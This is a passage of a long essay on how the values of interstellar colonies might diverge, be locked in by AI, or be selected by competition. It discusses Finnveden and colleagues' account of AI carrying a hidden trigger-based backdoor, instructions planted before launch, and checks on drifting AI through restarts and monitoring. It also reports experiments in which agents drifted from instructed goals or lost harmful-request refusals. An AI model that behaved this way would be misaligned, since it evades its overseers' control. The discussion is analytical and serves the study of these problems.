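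So isolation can turn change into disagreement, but something else has to cause the change. If a government carefully selected immortal colonists, they would be representative of the people at home and would have no new generations to teach. The case for divergence among them would then depend mostly on local discoveries and disagreements about what the constitution means.

An independent colony could also use AI to lock in its own values, as a ruler on Earth might. If every colony did so, the divisions between them would become permanent, and most people born afterward would have no more say in their values than if Earth had imposed its own everywhere.

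### Whether reflection could bring colonies back together

Colonies could also change a great deal and still end up agreeing. Two civilizations that never exchange a message will both discover that there is no largest prime number. If some moral claims are true in the same way, and careful thought leads people to them, even colonies too far apart to ever communicate might arrive at the same values.

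But the colonists would have to be moved by the moral truths they found. David Hume thought that reason alone cannot give anyone a motive, and if he was right, a colony might accept a moral truth and carry on as before. The colonists would also have to keep reflecting. A constitution that forbids amendments could prevent this, as could neighbors who take advantage of anyone who pauses to reflect.

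If there are no moral truths of this kind, where a colony ends up depends a lot on the moral judgments it starts with. Moral philosophers often compare general principles with their judgments about particular cases and adjust both until they fit, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Two colonies that start with different judgments could both apply this method perfectly and still disagree. Their common origin would make agreement more likely, since colonists with similar minds are likely to start from similar judgments, but it would help less if they had redesigned their minds. Philosophers on Earth have argued for about 2,500 years without settling the basic questions, though the colonies would have far longer.

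Colonies with different histories may also have different things to reason about. Crawford follows John Locke in holding that people cannot imagine anything genuinely new and have to discover it. If this applies to ethics, a colony that has lived beside alien life for a million years may understand something that the others could not work out by thinking and would have to be told. Crawford quotes the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who hoped that very different worlds would pool their experience and reach levels of mental and spiritual development that nobody can yet conceive.

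Colonies within the Milky Way could exchange messages if they were patient, but the longest exchange would take 175,000 years. If a colony has a 1% chance of a lasting change in its values every thousand years, there is an 83% chance that its values will change during that time. If the chance every thousand years is one in ten million, the chance of a change during the longest exchange is about one in 57,000, and the colonies could have thousands of exchanges before either was likely to change for reasons other than the exchanges themselves. Causally separated colonies could not exchange messages, so they would have to reach the same conclusions on their own.

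## The case that values are fixed at launch

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a civilization spread over many galaxies could keep the same values even though its parts would be too far apart to communicate. If every expedition leaves with the same values and can keep them stable, the colonies will go on sharing those values without needing contact.

Two accurate clocks set to the same time will still agree years later in different cities, although no signal passes between them. Settlements launched with the same fixed values could likewise stay in agreement without communicating. Under rule by messenger, each settlement would have to send to a central authority for instructions.

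Finnveden and colleagues expect the colonies to differ in some ways. Two colonies that meet after a long separation may have developed different methods and rules of thumb for pursuing the same goals. To settle such differences, the colonies could carry a perfectly preserved procedure that was agreed before launch. A civilization that only wanted to outlive the Sun could avoid most of the problem by settling a few neighbouring stars and staying in touch.

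The paper's discussion of space is short because it relies on a longer argument that an institution on Earth could store its values exactly and keep the AI systems that act on them loyal. Most of the methods the paper describes would work aboard a probe, but a central body that interprets the values for everybody would not.

### Minds instead of texts

Writing lets people influence the distant future, but a text leaves out most of what its author thought. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. Nobody can find out what its authors would have said about a moral problem created by a new technology. A colony with only a written constitution would have the same trouble.

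One proposal is to store values as whole minds that can answer questions. Such a mind could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. It could also be an AGI that spends a long time with the founders, asks them how their principles apply to many odd cases, and keeps enough data about them to predict what they would have said about other cases.

Finnveden and colleagues prefer the AGI to copies of a human brain, which might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Human values also change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. They suggest that people change in these ways because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, and that developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave much of this tendency out of the system.

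The AGI might misunderstand its founders, but the founders could reasonably accept a system that got their values mostly right. The alternative is to trust many generations of descendants, each of which passes its values on imperfectly, whereas the imperfect transfer to an AGI happens only once. Lock-in doesn't require that transfer to be very accurate, as long as every colony gets the same result.

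### Copying without errors

A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and over millions of years stray radiation and ageing hardware will flip some of them. The simplest protection is to keep three copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a probability *e* of being wrong and that the copies fail independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three do, which has probability *e*³. The total is

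3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, or one in 3,400. That chance falls very quickly with more copies.

Voting helps only while each copy is more likely to be right than wrong. If *e* is one half, the majority's error rate is also one half, and if *e* is higher, the majority does worse than a single copy. A colony therefore has to compare its copies and repair them before too many errors build up.

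It is easy to store a mind accurately for a very long time. Suppose that a mind takes up a million billion bits, and that each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping every thousand years, which is far worse than ordinary computer memory. Every thousand years, machines compare 41 copies bit by bit and overwrite any bit that differs from the majority. After a billion years, the chance that even one bit of the mind is wrong is about two in ten billion.

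Keeping 41 full copies also uses more storage than necessary. Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem from information theory that, for long enough messages, a good code can make errors arbitrarily rare while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. Errors can also occur while the mind is thinking. To prevent this, a computer can run each part of a calculation several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. A calculation that would otherwise take *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is feasible even when *w* is enormous.

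Error correction uses energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that fixing an error means erasing information, which takes a minimum amount of energy that no civilization can avoid using. But at the present temperature of space, resetting every bit of all 41 copies every thousand years for a billion years would take a theoretical minimum of only about one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Real machines would use much more, but a star provides plenty of energy.

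A meteor that hits a computer destroys all its bits at once, and no error-correcting code can recover them. The colony would therefore need copies in many places around its star. Finnveden and colleagues note that accidents of this size are rare and hard to miss, so the colony would know when to replace a lost copy from the others.

### When every copy has the same flaw

The three-copy formula assumes that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for stray radiation, but copies of one mind also share every mistake in the original. Suppose there is a probability *s* that a shared flaw makes all the copies give the same wrong answer. The majority is then wrong with probability

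*s* + (1 − *s*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

This can't fall below *s*, however many copies there are. The table shows what happens when each copy has a 1% chance of failing by itself and there is a 0.1% chance of a shared flaw.

| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong majority if failures are independent | With a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
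| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The original AGI might have misunderstood part of the constitution, or someone might have hidden an instruction in it before the probes left. Error correction would then preserve the flaw for a billion years along with everything else.

Testing before launch would catch many such flaws but perhaps not all. Finnveden and colleagues describe a system that misbehaves only when it receives an input its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a particular very large number, which anyone can check by multiplying but which could take longer to find than the testers have. They suggest supervising a system whenever it receives a kind of input nobody has tested, and building tools that let supervisors read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could make its AI readable enough for this, though they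 are very uncertain.

A government could also send several AGIs that separate teams designed differently. They would be less likely to share a flaw, but more likely to disagree about difficult cases even when none was faulty.

The effect of a shared flaw depends on what triggers it. If every colony will encounter the trigger, such as a discovery in physics, they may all change in the same way, and their values would still match each other's but no longer match the government's. If the trigger is a local event, some colonies will change and others won't. In the earlier calculation for a thousand colonies, each colony's changes were independent, which made it very unlikely that all of them would stay the same. Colonies that run the same mind are more likely to stay loyal or fail together, so the chance that none of them changes could be much higher.

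### Changes that are not errors

The values of a colony's AI systems could also change without any data being corrupted. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly. But, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it doesn't protect against changes that come from running the program correctly, and a system that runs a colony must keep learning about the local planets and how to deal better with local problems.

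Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a person who learns a great deal may come to want different things. Finnveden and colleagues think the same could be true of AGI, and that it is hard to be confident that learning would never shift its values. If an AI system instead kept its goals in a separate file, learning would not change them, and copying the file accurately would be enough to preserve them.

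Concepts can also change their meaning. Suppose the founders had written the constitution before Einstein and required all colonies to vote at the same moment. Under relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time, so the rule has no single meaning. The colony would still have the text and an AGI with an exact record of what the founders said about it, but the founders had assumed something false. This problem is usually called an *ontological crisis*. Nobody can test for it fully in advance, since that would require knowing what the colony will discover.

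To limit these changes, Finnveden and colleagues would give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. Working systems would go back to an earlier, tested state as often as their jobs allowed. For important decisions, the colony would reload the original AGI, as MacAskill's government does, but in several copies. It would describe the situation to each in a different way and a different order, and let them argue and vote. The copies could also help to decide what the others should hear. (If AI systems have feelings, all this restarting and testing might be monstrous. The authors raise the point, but they also want to know what an unscrupulous ruler could do.)

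The fresh copies would have to distinguish a system whose values had drifted from one that had learned something important. Sometimes a system will plainly contradict its founding values. In less obvious cases, a fresh copy given a fair summary of the system's plans might conclude with confidence that they break a rule its values treat as absolute. A verdict that depends on the order in which the system received the arguments is also suspicious. None of these tests is conclusive, and the same difficulty already arises with much simpler systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes telling drift from acceptable adaptation as an open challenge.

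Restarting also becomes less useful over time. A copy made at launch and woken a million years later knows nothing about what happened in between. It has to learn a lot of history before it can judge anything complicated. Somebody has to choose what to tell it, and what it learns could shift its values too.

If the copies still can't agree, a cautious institution can pick an option that is clearly not disastrous and avoid the subject from then on. It could also forbid philosophy, or even stop all technological progress, so that no unfamiliar questions came up. As Finnveden and colleagues observe, even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody was allowed to examine it.

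Experiments on present-day AI agents show that goals can drift without any copying error. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four AI models run a simulated investment fund, first for profit and then to cut carbon emissions. Three of the four often failed to switch fully. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models in a similar simulation, with messages pressing them to abandon their goal, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But some of these models did drift when they took over from a weaker model that had already gone off course, which is a concern for a plan that relies on fresh copies reading old records. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*,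 gave coding agents 12 tasks, told them to put efficiency before security, and placed arguments for security in the code comments. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs, though two other models rarely broke it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested an agent that learned from its own past work. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of learning. These tests were short, most of them used goals that the agents had read in their instructions rather than acquired in training, and nobody had built the agents to be stable for long periods. They are therefore very weak evidence about what would happen over a million years to an AGI that its builders had tested for centuries.

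### An interpreter on every probe

Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways to check that a large number of AI systems stay loyal. Each system can have its own understanding of the institution's values, while others check that this understanding hasn't changed. Alternatively, one central body can interpret the values, and every other system only has to aim to do what that body would tell it.

For complicated values, they lean toward relying on the central body, which can put enormous effort into getting each interpretation right. Supervisors can test whether a system correctly predicts the central body's rulings, which is easier than testing whether it has understood a whole moral outlook. A system that meets an unfamiliar problem can consult the central body. If the values don't settle a question, the central body can choose an answer for everyone to follow. They warn that if different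 parts of the institution kept their own versions of the values, those versions would be more likely to diverge, and the parts might end up in conflict.

The paper adds that this works only as far as the speed of light allows, so colonies around distant stars would have to rely on the arrangement it describes as riskier. Its discussion of space assumes that each expedition has stable values, and it doesn't return to the problem.

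A government could try to keep interpretations of its constitution consistent by putting a copy of the same interpreter on every probe. This would work for some questions and prevent many disagreements about the text, because identical programs that start in the same state and receive the same input will produce the same output. If two colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy ask in exactly the same words whether a person's ten thousand copies get one vote or ten thousand, they will get the same ruling without exchanging a message.

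But colonies will usually give their interpreters different information. One colony may have found alien microbes, while another may have had a civil war, and its interpreter needs that history to make sense of the case. Suppose such differences lead two interpreters to disagree in 0.1% of difficult cases. After a thousand of these cases, there is a 63% chance that they have disagreed at least once.

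Whether this matters depends a lot on how the interpreter treats its earlier rulings. If the colony restarts it for every case without telling it about previous ones, a disagreement affects only the case where it arose. If rulings count as precedents, as they do in many courts, one disagreement can lead to others, and the two colonies may slowly end up with different constitutions. But an interpreter that ignored its precedents might contradict itself every few years, which would make life difficult for the residents.

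The government could settle many questions before launch by asking the interpreter to rule on millions of hypothetical cases and sending the answers along. It would have enough time, since even a million-year delay would put very few galaxies out of reach, though a rival might leave in the meantime. The government could also keep broadcasting new rulings, even to colonies that can never reply, but it would have to guess what they needed to know. For cases where fresh copies of the interpreter disagree, the constitution could include a default, such as doing whatever changes least.

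Simple values, such as a ban on a certain weapon, need much less interpretation. Finnveden and colleagues note that a system enforcing such a ban doesn't have to treat every borderline case exactly as its makers would have. "Preserve democracy" is much harder to apply to beings who can copy themselves. Founders who cared most about uniformity would therefore have a reason to choose simpler values than they would otherwise want.

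Some values cannot be put into practice without contact. If the founders wanted the whole civilization to make its decisions by a common vote, no colony beyond the reach of messages could comply, however loyal its AGI was. Sandberg and colleagues similarly note that a civilization that values knowledge only when all its members share it would gain much less by expanding far beyond its own supercluster of galaxies.

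Colonies with an interpreter on board could probably stay within a narrow range of values, which is all that value lock-in requires, but they would be less likely to agree on every difficult case. Whether the result is also universal value lock-in depends on how much two colonies can disagree and still count as having the same values.

### When two colonies meet

Two colonies could settle their differences using sealed copies of the original AGI, although Finnveden and colleagues do not spell out a procedure. Each colony would bring out its copy, and the two sides would compare the copies bit by bit. If they matched, each copy would study the histories of both colonies and rule on the dispute. Two identical minds with identical information should reach the same conclusion, so neither side could accuse the other's judge of bias.

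This procedure could work well for colonies that are still loyal but have developed different methods. It would be less useful if one of them had changed its values. A matching copy shows that a colony has kept the original AGI, but not that anyone there obeys it. A colony that no longer shared the founders' values would have no reason to accept a ruling it disliked, unless the other colony was strong enough to enforce it. The procedure therefore can't replace stable values, because each colony has to keep wanting to follow it.

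### How much confidence the argument supports

The authors give odds of trillion-year stability for society in general (better than even, and at least 20%), but no separate odds for a society whose parts are out of contact.

Proponents are most confident that values could stay fixed for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization there could give up on growth and new technology, leaving its AI systems with little to learn and few occasions to change. A civilization that wants to leave Earth has to make a good deal of progress first. It could then stop and send finished technology with the probes, but they would still arrive in places nobody had seen up close.

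They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, and they think it more likely than not that an institution could get rid of almost all the internal drift it wanted to. However, they say they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

They also make exceptions for events outside the institution's control. It could run out of usable energy. It could also face surprises in physics, since the universe is more than 13 billion years old and people have studied it for only a few centuries. They consider aliens the most likely cause of trouble, because an alien civilization might already be more powerful when the two meet. But they cite models in which humanity's descendants would not see another civilization for billions of years. And once the expansion of the universe has isolated each group of galaxies, an institution that controls a whole group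 will no longer face outside interference.

### Plans that nobody can renegotiate

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that nobody has seen any aliens because older civilizations may have spread widely and then gone to sleep until the universe is colder, as in the strategy Ord describes. Waiting the full 1.4 trillion years could multiply the computation they get from the same resources by up to 10³⁰. But colonies would have to keep their agreement to wait long after they could no longer communicate. Groups of galaxies would be completely cut off from each other for most of that time, and any group could wake up early without the others ever finding out.

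They suggest that decisions made before launch could still hold after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions are somehow self-enforcing. This is one assumption behind their hypothesis, and they do not explain how the enforcement would work. However, they need coordination to be only very good, not perfect.

Finnveden and colleagues describe one possible way to make an agreement self-enforcing. Groups with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to do so. If every probe carried such a system, rivals who did not trust each other could still settle space together. The values fixed at launch would be those of the compromise rather than any group's first choice.

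A plan that nobody can change later also gives its makers a reason to be careful. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization may have good reasons for its values and still think those values could be wrong. If it has to plan its expansion early and cannot renegotiate after launching its probes, it may be rational to leave room for other theories of what is valuable, especially where this gives up little. For instance, a government that is 90% sure that only happiness matters, but suspects knowledge might matter too, could reserve a hundred of its thousand stars for research. If the reservation held, the stars would stay divided between the two values, even though a single government had planned their use.

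How final the launch is depends partly on how fast the probes travel, because a radio message can overtake them. For a journey of *d* light-years at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, a message will arrive before the probe if it leaves no more than

*d*(1/*v* − 1)

years after launch. If the probe travels to the far edge of the Milky Way at 99% of light speed, the government has about 700 years to change its mind. At half the speed of light it has 71,000 years. Even after the probe has arrived, new instructions could amend the colony's constitution, provided the builders had designed the colony to accept them.

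If a colony lets Earth amend its values, anyone who later controls the transmitter can change them, including a successor the founders would have hated or a thief with stolen codes. A ruler who wanted its own values to last would probably build probes that ignored these messages. A ruler who doubted its own judgment might leave the channel open, but then the colony's values would depend on who governed Earth for as long as Earth's signals could reach the colony.

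## The case that competition selects the colonists' values

Values fixed at launch could govern very little of the future, even if every colony that carries them preserves them perfectly, because colonists with other values could reach most of the stars first. Hanson built his 1998 model around this possibility. In the model, the fastest colonists eventually occupy the frontier, whatever the founders wanted. Random changes in values matter only because they produce new kinds of colonist, some of whom are faster.

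### Hanson's race

Each colony in the model decides how long to grow at its oasis, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far they will fly, and how much to spend on making them hard to destroy. Suppose that a colony has resources *R* when it launches, that each seed costs *C*, and that *A* seeds have to leave for one to survive the flight. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

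*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

Waiting longer increases *R* but also holds the family back. If colonists grow for *s* years and their seeds then fly *x* light-years at speed *v*, the family advances at an average speed of

*x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*).

In a simple example, two families of colonies send out seeds that fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light. In the first family, each colony grows for 100 years and founds ten new colonies. In the second, each colony leaves after 60 years with a tenth of the resources and founds only one. The first family multiplies, but it advances at about 8% of light speed, while the second advances at 12.5%. After 100,000 years the second family is about 4,200 light-years ahead and still reaching stars that nobody has settled.

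As long as colonists at the front can each found more than one new colony, some can give up the extra colonies to travel faster and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that at a stable front *G* is exactly 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives, whether it launches ten or a trillion.

With losses like these, making seeds tougher is very valuable. Suppose that one seed in a trillion survives and that the danger is the same in every light-year. Halving the danger raises the odds to one in a million, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed. Haste has a limit, however, because a colony whose economy is still growing at its fastest can make many more seeds by waiting a short time. Colonists at the front therefore leave only once growth has started to slow.

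Bad luck makes most families fall behind. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they go on trying to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Far behind the front there would be few inhabitants and a lot of unused starlight and matter, because families trying to catch up have no use for projects that take a long time to produce results.

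Hanson meant his model partly to explain why the galaxy looks so empty if aliens have already crossed it. That emptiness gives the model little support because, as he says, nothing in the sky is puzzling if expanding civilizations are extremely rare.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says life at the front is about as hard as it is for most wild animals. Colonists spend very little on luxuries, although he thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in what they do. He also says we can infer little from selection about their music, languages or even what kinds of minds they have. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

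### What the race requires

Selection works only if colonists differ in their values or can change them, and are free to act on the differences. The model's other assumptions are that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, that technology has stopped improving, and that the wave of settlement has been spreading long enough for the fastest families to pull ahead.

Hanson thinks a strong central government could prevent the race if, for a million years, it kept all colonists close to one standard personality and got each of them to stop neighbors and descendants from deviating. This is easiest early on, while Earth is still growing richer and inventing things, because its later ships can overrun any colonists who misbehave. When growth slows, reprisals become harder, and once enough varied colonists are far enough away, nobody can stop the race. In an online discussion of the model in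 March 1998, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead, since the wave is already moving at the fastest speed anyone can sustain.

A government that sent its own probes to a thousand stars before anyone else had launched would fit these assumptions poorly. All its colonies would start with the same values, so the government would have no faster rivals unless a colony changed. Error correction could make accidental changes extremely rare, and Hanson wrote in April 1998 that it was not clear how much such colonists would mutate. His model assumes enough variety among colonists and doesn't show that it will arise.

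### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In a 2012 reply, Shulman grants that there may be plenty of variety but denies that better values would lose. He imagines two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and their way of life produces much less welfare, or more suffering than happiness.

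The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy, so the Locusts may not win just because they never stop to build anything pleasant. The Eudaimonians can send nearly identical probes at nearly the same speed, live just as frugally, and start creating good lives only after they have reached the most distant galaxies available.

The only extra thing a Eudaimonian probe has to carry is an instruction about what to do afterward. The AI system, star charts and technical knowledge that any probe needs might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the instruction would add perhaps a billionth to this data. The data storage might itself be a very small part of the probe compared with its engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment. He therefore guesses that the instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by only one part in a trillion. The instruction could also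 be just to obey later orders that travel behind the front.

In the time the Locusts take to cover 10 billion light-years, a penalty of one part in a trillion puts the Eudaimonians

10,000,000,000 × 0.000000000001 = 0.01 light-years

behind.

At first the Eudaimonians, like the Locusts, would burn whole star systems to help the front move faster, if this gained them more than it used up. But as the universe fills, fewer empty galaxies are left to win, so burning systems becomes less worthwhile. The last systems they settle have nothing beyond them, so people there can start enjoying themselves at once.

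Hanson said this could work for a civilization that controlled a large part of the initial frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the front. He thought this would take much foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

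Shulman's answer relies on the same technology as the rest of the case for fixing values at launch. The probe has to act like a Locust for up to billions of years and then stop. Its builders could watch it expand, but they would have to rely on simulations and their understanding of its design to know that it would stop.

### What a small lag costs

How much territory the slower civilization loses depends on how its lag compares with its head start. Suppose that the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, leave at the same moment and travel at almost the speed of light, and that the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *ε*. By the time they have gone *r* light-years, they are *εr* light-years behind. But they are closer to everything on their own side of the sky, by up to 10 light-years. They reach a place first if this advantage is larger than their lag. At a large distance *r*, the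 share of places they reach first is

½ × (1 − *εr*/10),

or zero if *εr* is more than 10. The last column of the table adds this up over every distance out to 10 billion light-years.

| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Equivalent delay at launch | Share of the volume the slower side reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 4 days | just under 50% |
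| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 1 year | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 10 years | 13% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 light-years | 100 years | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million light-years | 100 million years | practically none |

With Shulman's figure, the Eudaimonians get almost exactly half, but only because the reachable universe is finite. If it were infinite, the lag would keep growing until the Locusts surrounded them, leaving them a sphere 10/*ε* light-years across. For a penalty of one in a trillion, that sphere would be 10 trillion light-years across, about 300 times the width of the reachable universe, so both sides would run out of galaxies to settle long before the Locusts could surround the Eudaimonians. For a penalty of 1%, the sphere would be only 1,000 light-years across.

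Luck would make a real race less predictable. Stars are unevenly spaced, probes hit meteorites, and one expedition may take a week longer than another to build its first factory. Such accidents would outweigh a lag of 0.01 light-years, and probably one of 10 light-years. This matters especially for rivals who both start from the Solar System, because the slower one has no 10-light-year gap to protect it. But no plausible run of luck makes up 100 million light-years, 40 times the distance to Andromeda.

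Leaving late is as bad as travelling slowly. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for, so a civilization that expects better engines soon should wait for them. Waiting for any other reason is dangerous if there are rivals. Ord's estimate that a million-year delay would lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies assumes that nobody else wants them. If Locusts left immediately, Eudaimonians who first spent a million years thinking about ethics would reach every galaxy a million years after them.

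Slower colonists might still find something to live on. In his 1998 paper, Hanson notes that a second, slower wave could use whatever grew too slowly to interest the first colonists. The volume a wave can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a second wave 79% as fast as the first would reach about half as much space, and one 99% as fast would reach 97%. Hanson did not model these later waves in detail and considers this perhaps the paper's most serious gap. If later waves are common, the fastest colonists could win the frontier and still leave most of the universe's resources to others.

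### How many chances selection gets

Shulman's argument concerns the cost of carrying values, but burning more fuel might also give the Locusts an advantage. Sandberg works out how much speed it buys. Suppose that a colony makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and turns the rest into energy with perfect efficiency. The probes then travel at

*c* × √(1 − *f*²).

If a colony burns 10 times the mass of its probes to launch them, they reach 99.5% of light speed. With 100 times the mass they reach 99.995%, and with 1,000 times they reach 99.99995%. The last step adds only 0.005% to the speed, but over 10 billion light-years it gives a lead of about 500,000 light-years. Without some other limit, then, the colony would always have a reason to burn more.

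Sandberg thinks dust and gas set the speed limit. At these speeds a grain of dust explodes on impact, and the thin gas between stars acts like a beam of high-energy protons. Heavier shielding helps, but heating and radiation damage eventually stop a probe made of ordinary matter from going any faster. Once both sides reach the limit, a Locust gains nothing by burning more fuel per probe. He concludes that even very fast settlement would use only a tiny part of the resources it reached. An exception is a close race in which each side sends enormous numbers of probes, hoping that one gets lucky.

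Below the limit, the richer side usually wins if each can see what the other is doing, since it can copy its rival's plan and carry it out faster. But a poorer side can sometimes win with a clever strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the Solar System's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years for the direct trip, but it settles nearby stars first, pools their resources and arrives after 214. Neither result depends on why the two groups want the target.

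Selection on values also needs many generations, which Hanson's colonists have because they travel in short hops. At 10 light-years per hop, crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations, so an unusually fast family has plenty of time to appear and pull ahead. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg describe a different plan in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). A civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends others to all the stars in its galaxy. Settlement therefore takes two generations. If a colony in a distant galaxy did turn into Locusts, probes from home would already be on their way to all the neighboring galaxies.

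Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably and rapidly travels even one million light-years in a single trip. Nobody knows whether he is right, because it depends on how well machines survive millions of years in flight. Probes could also stop occasionally on the way. Sandberg finds that probes travelling at half the speed of light could nearly double their range by stopping every billion years to accelerate again, but such a journey would still involve only dozens of generations.

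### Parasites and mutualists

*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2018) describes a simulation that seems at first to support Hanson. The simulation treats each civilization as an organism living on a host, its home planet, and gives it a fixed score between −1, for mutualists that benefit their planet, and +1, for parasites that exploit it. Parasites are more likely to destroy themselves before they can leave home. When civilizations could settle only the planets around their own star, extreme mutualists ended up about five times as common as extreme parasites.

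Starling and Forgan then allowed travel between stars at three different top speeds. At a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, the peak number of parasitic civilizations roughly doubled. At a ten-thousandth, which is about twice the current speed of the space probe Voyager 1, parasites became the most common type. At a thousandth, they dominated, and the peak number of mutualists fell by a factor of three.

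However, the rules of the simulation produce much of this result. Only parasites can travel between stars, and the more parasitic they are, the faster they go. The mutualists therefore cannot travel like parasites and behave better later, as the Eudaimonians do. Parasites take over planets that have life but have not yet evolved intelligence. Their colonies never found further colonies, so there is no moving frontier for the fastest to dominate. The simulation also leaves out robotic probes. Starling and Forgan call their model speculative and simplistic, and warn that how fast parasites take over depends heavily on the number of civilizations in the galaxy, which is very uncertain.

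The simulation is more useful as a reminder that exploitation does harm at home. Hanson's model starts after a civilization has learned to travel between stars, and the most reckless ones may not survive that long.

### Values that slow their holders down

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone in a race wastes resources but would prefer not to, so they could all gain by agreeing to stop. In the second, some competitors are "Locusts", who want to burn resources, so nobody can make such an agreement with them.

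Shulman's recommendation to copy the Locusts relies on what Paul Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that people with good values can do whatever their rivals do to gain power, and then use the power differently. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. Suppose that Locusts burn each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians could keep pace by doing the same, but they would burn the galaxies they wanted to live in and could lose most of what they were competing for.

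People with good values may also refuse to use some winning strategies. Carlsmith's examples include refusing to lie or steal, and refusing to use methods that cause suffering. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness their rivals may lack, and people who don't care what their descendants value don't have to spend resources preventing value drift. None of these handicaps would add mass to a probe. Locusts could also emerge gradually. Colonists who come to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and competition would then favor descendants who value it even more.

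Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics of space settlement. He also admits that he can choose which rival values to consider. For any set of values, some other possible set will beat it, but real competition may never produce that other set. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that settled systems would be easy to defend, and therefore estimated that ignoring Locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The same reader thought that a rush to launch, which would favor people who don't stop to think, could destroy about as much value as Locusts would.

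Carlsmith tentatively suggests preventing Locust-like values from arising or growing powerful, for example by banning the creation of agents that have them. He finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could also be a tyranny. He does not think a universe of Locusts would necessarily be worthless. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware mind is conscious, they would be conscious.

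### When selection would override the founders

If one government launches every probe, selection can displace its values only through its own colonies. A colony would have to change its values, expand faster as a result, and still have a lot of unclaimed space ahead of it. None of this is likely if probes are already heading for every galaxy at close to the highest possible speed. But if settlement spreads from star to star at well below that speed, one faster colony might be enough for this to happen.

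If several groups launch, their values vary from the start, and the result depends on how much those values slow each group down. A preference about what to do with the stars in the end causes almost no delay, but preferences about how to behave on the way can cause a lot. Suppose that colonies normally spend 100 years growing and 10 years in flight, but one group insists on a year of public debate before each launch. Each stage takes that group 111 years instead of 110, which makes it about 0.9% slower, so over 10 billion light-years it falls about 90 million light-years behind. If the same group sent probes directly to every galaxy, it would hold only two debates and lose two years.

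So in a long race of short hops, selection would eliminate any scruple that takes time, including debates before launch and refusals to settle planets with native life. The founders' final aims could survive if the colonists were willing to give up their scruples until the race was over. Founders who weren't willing would need an agreement with their rivals before anyone left because, as Sandberg warns, nobody can enforce coordination once the colonies are far apart.

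## The case that the first settlement wave fixes who holds what

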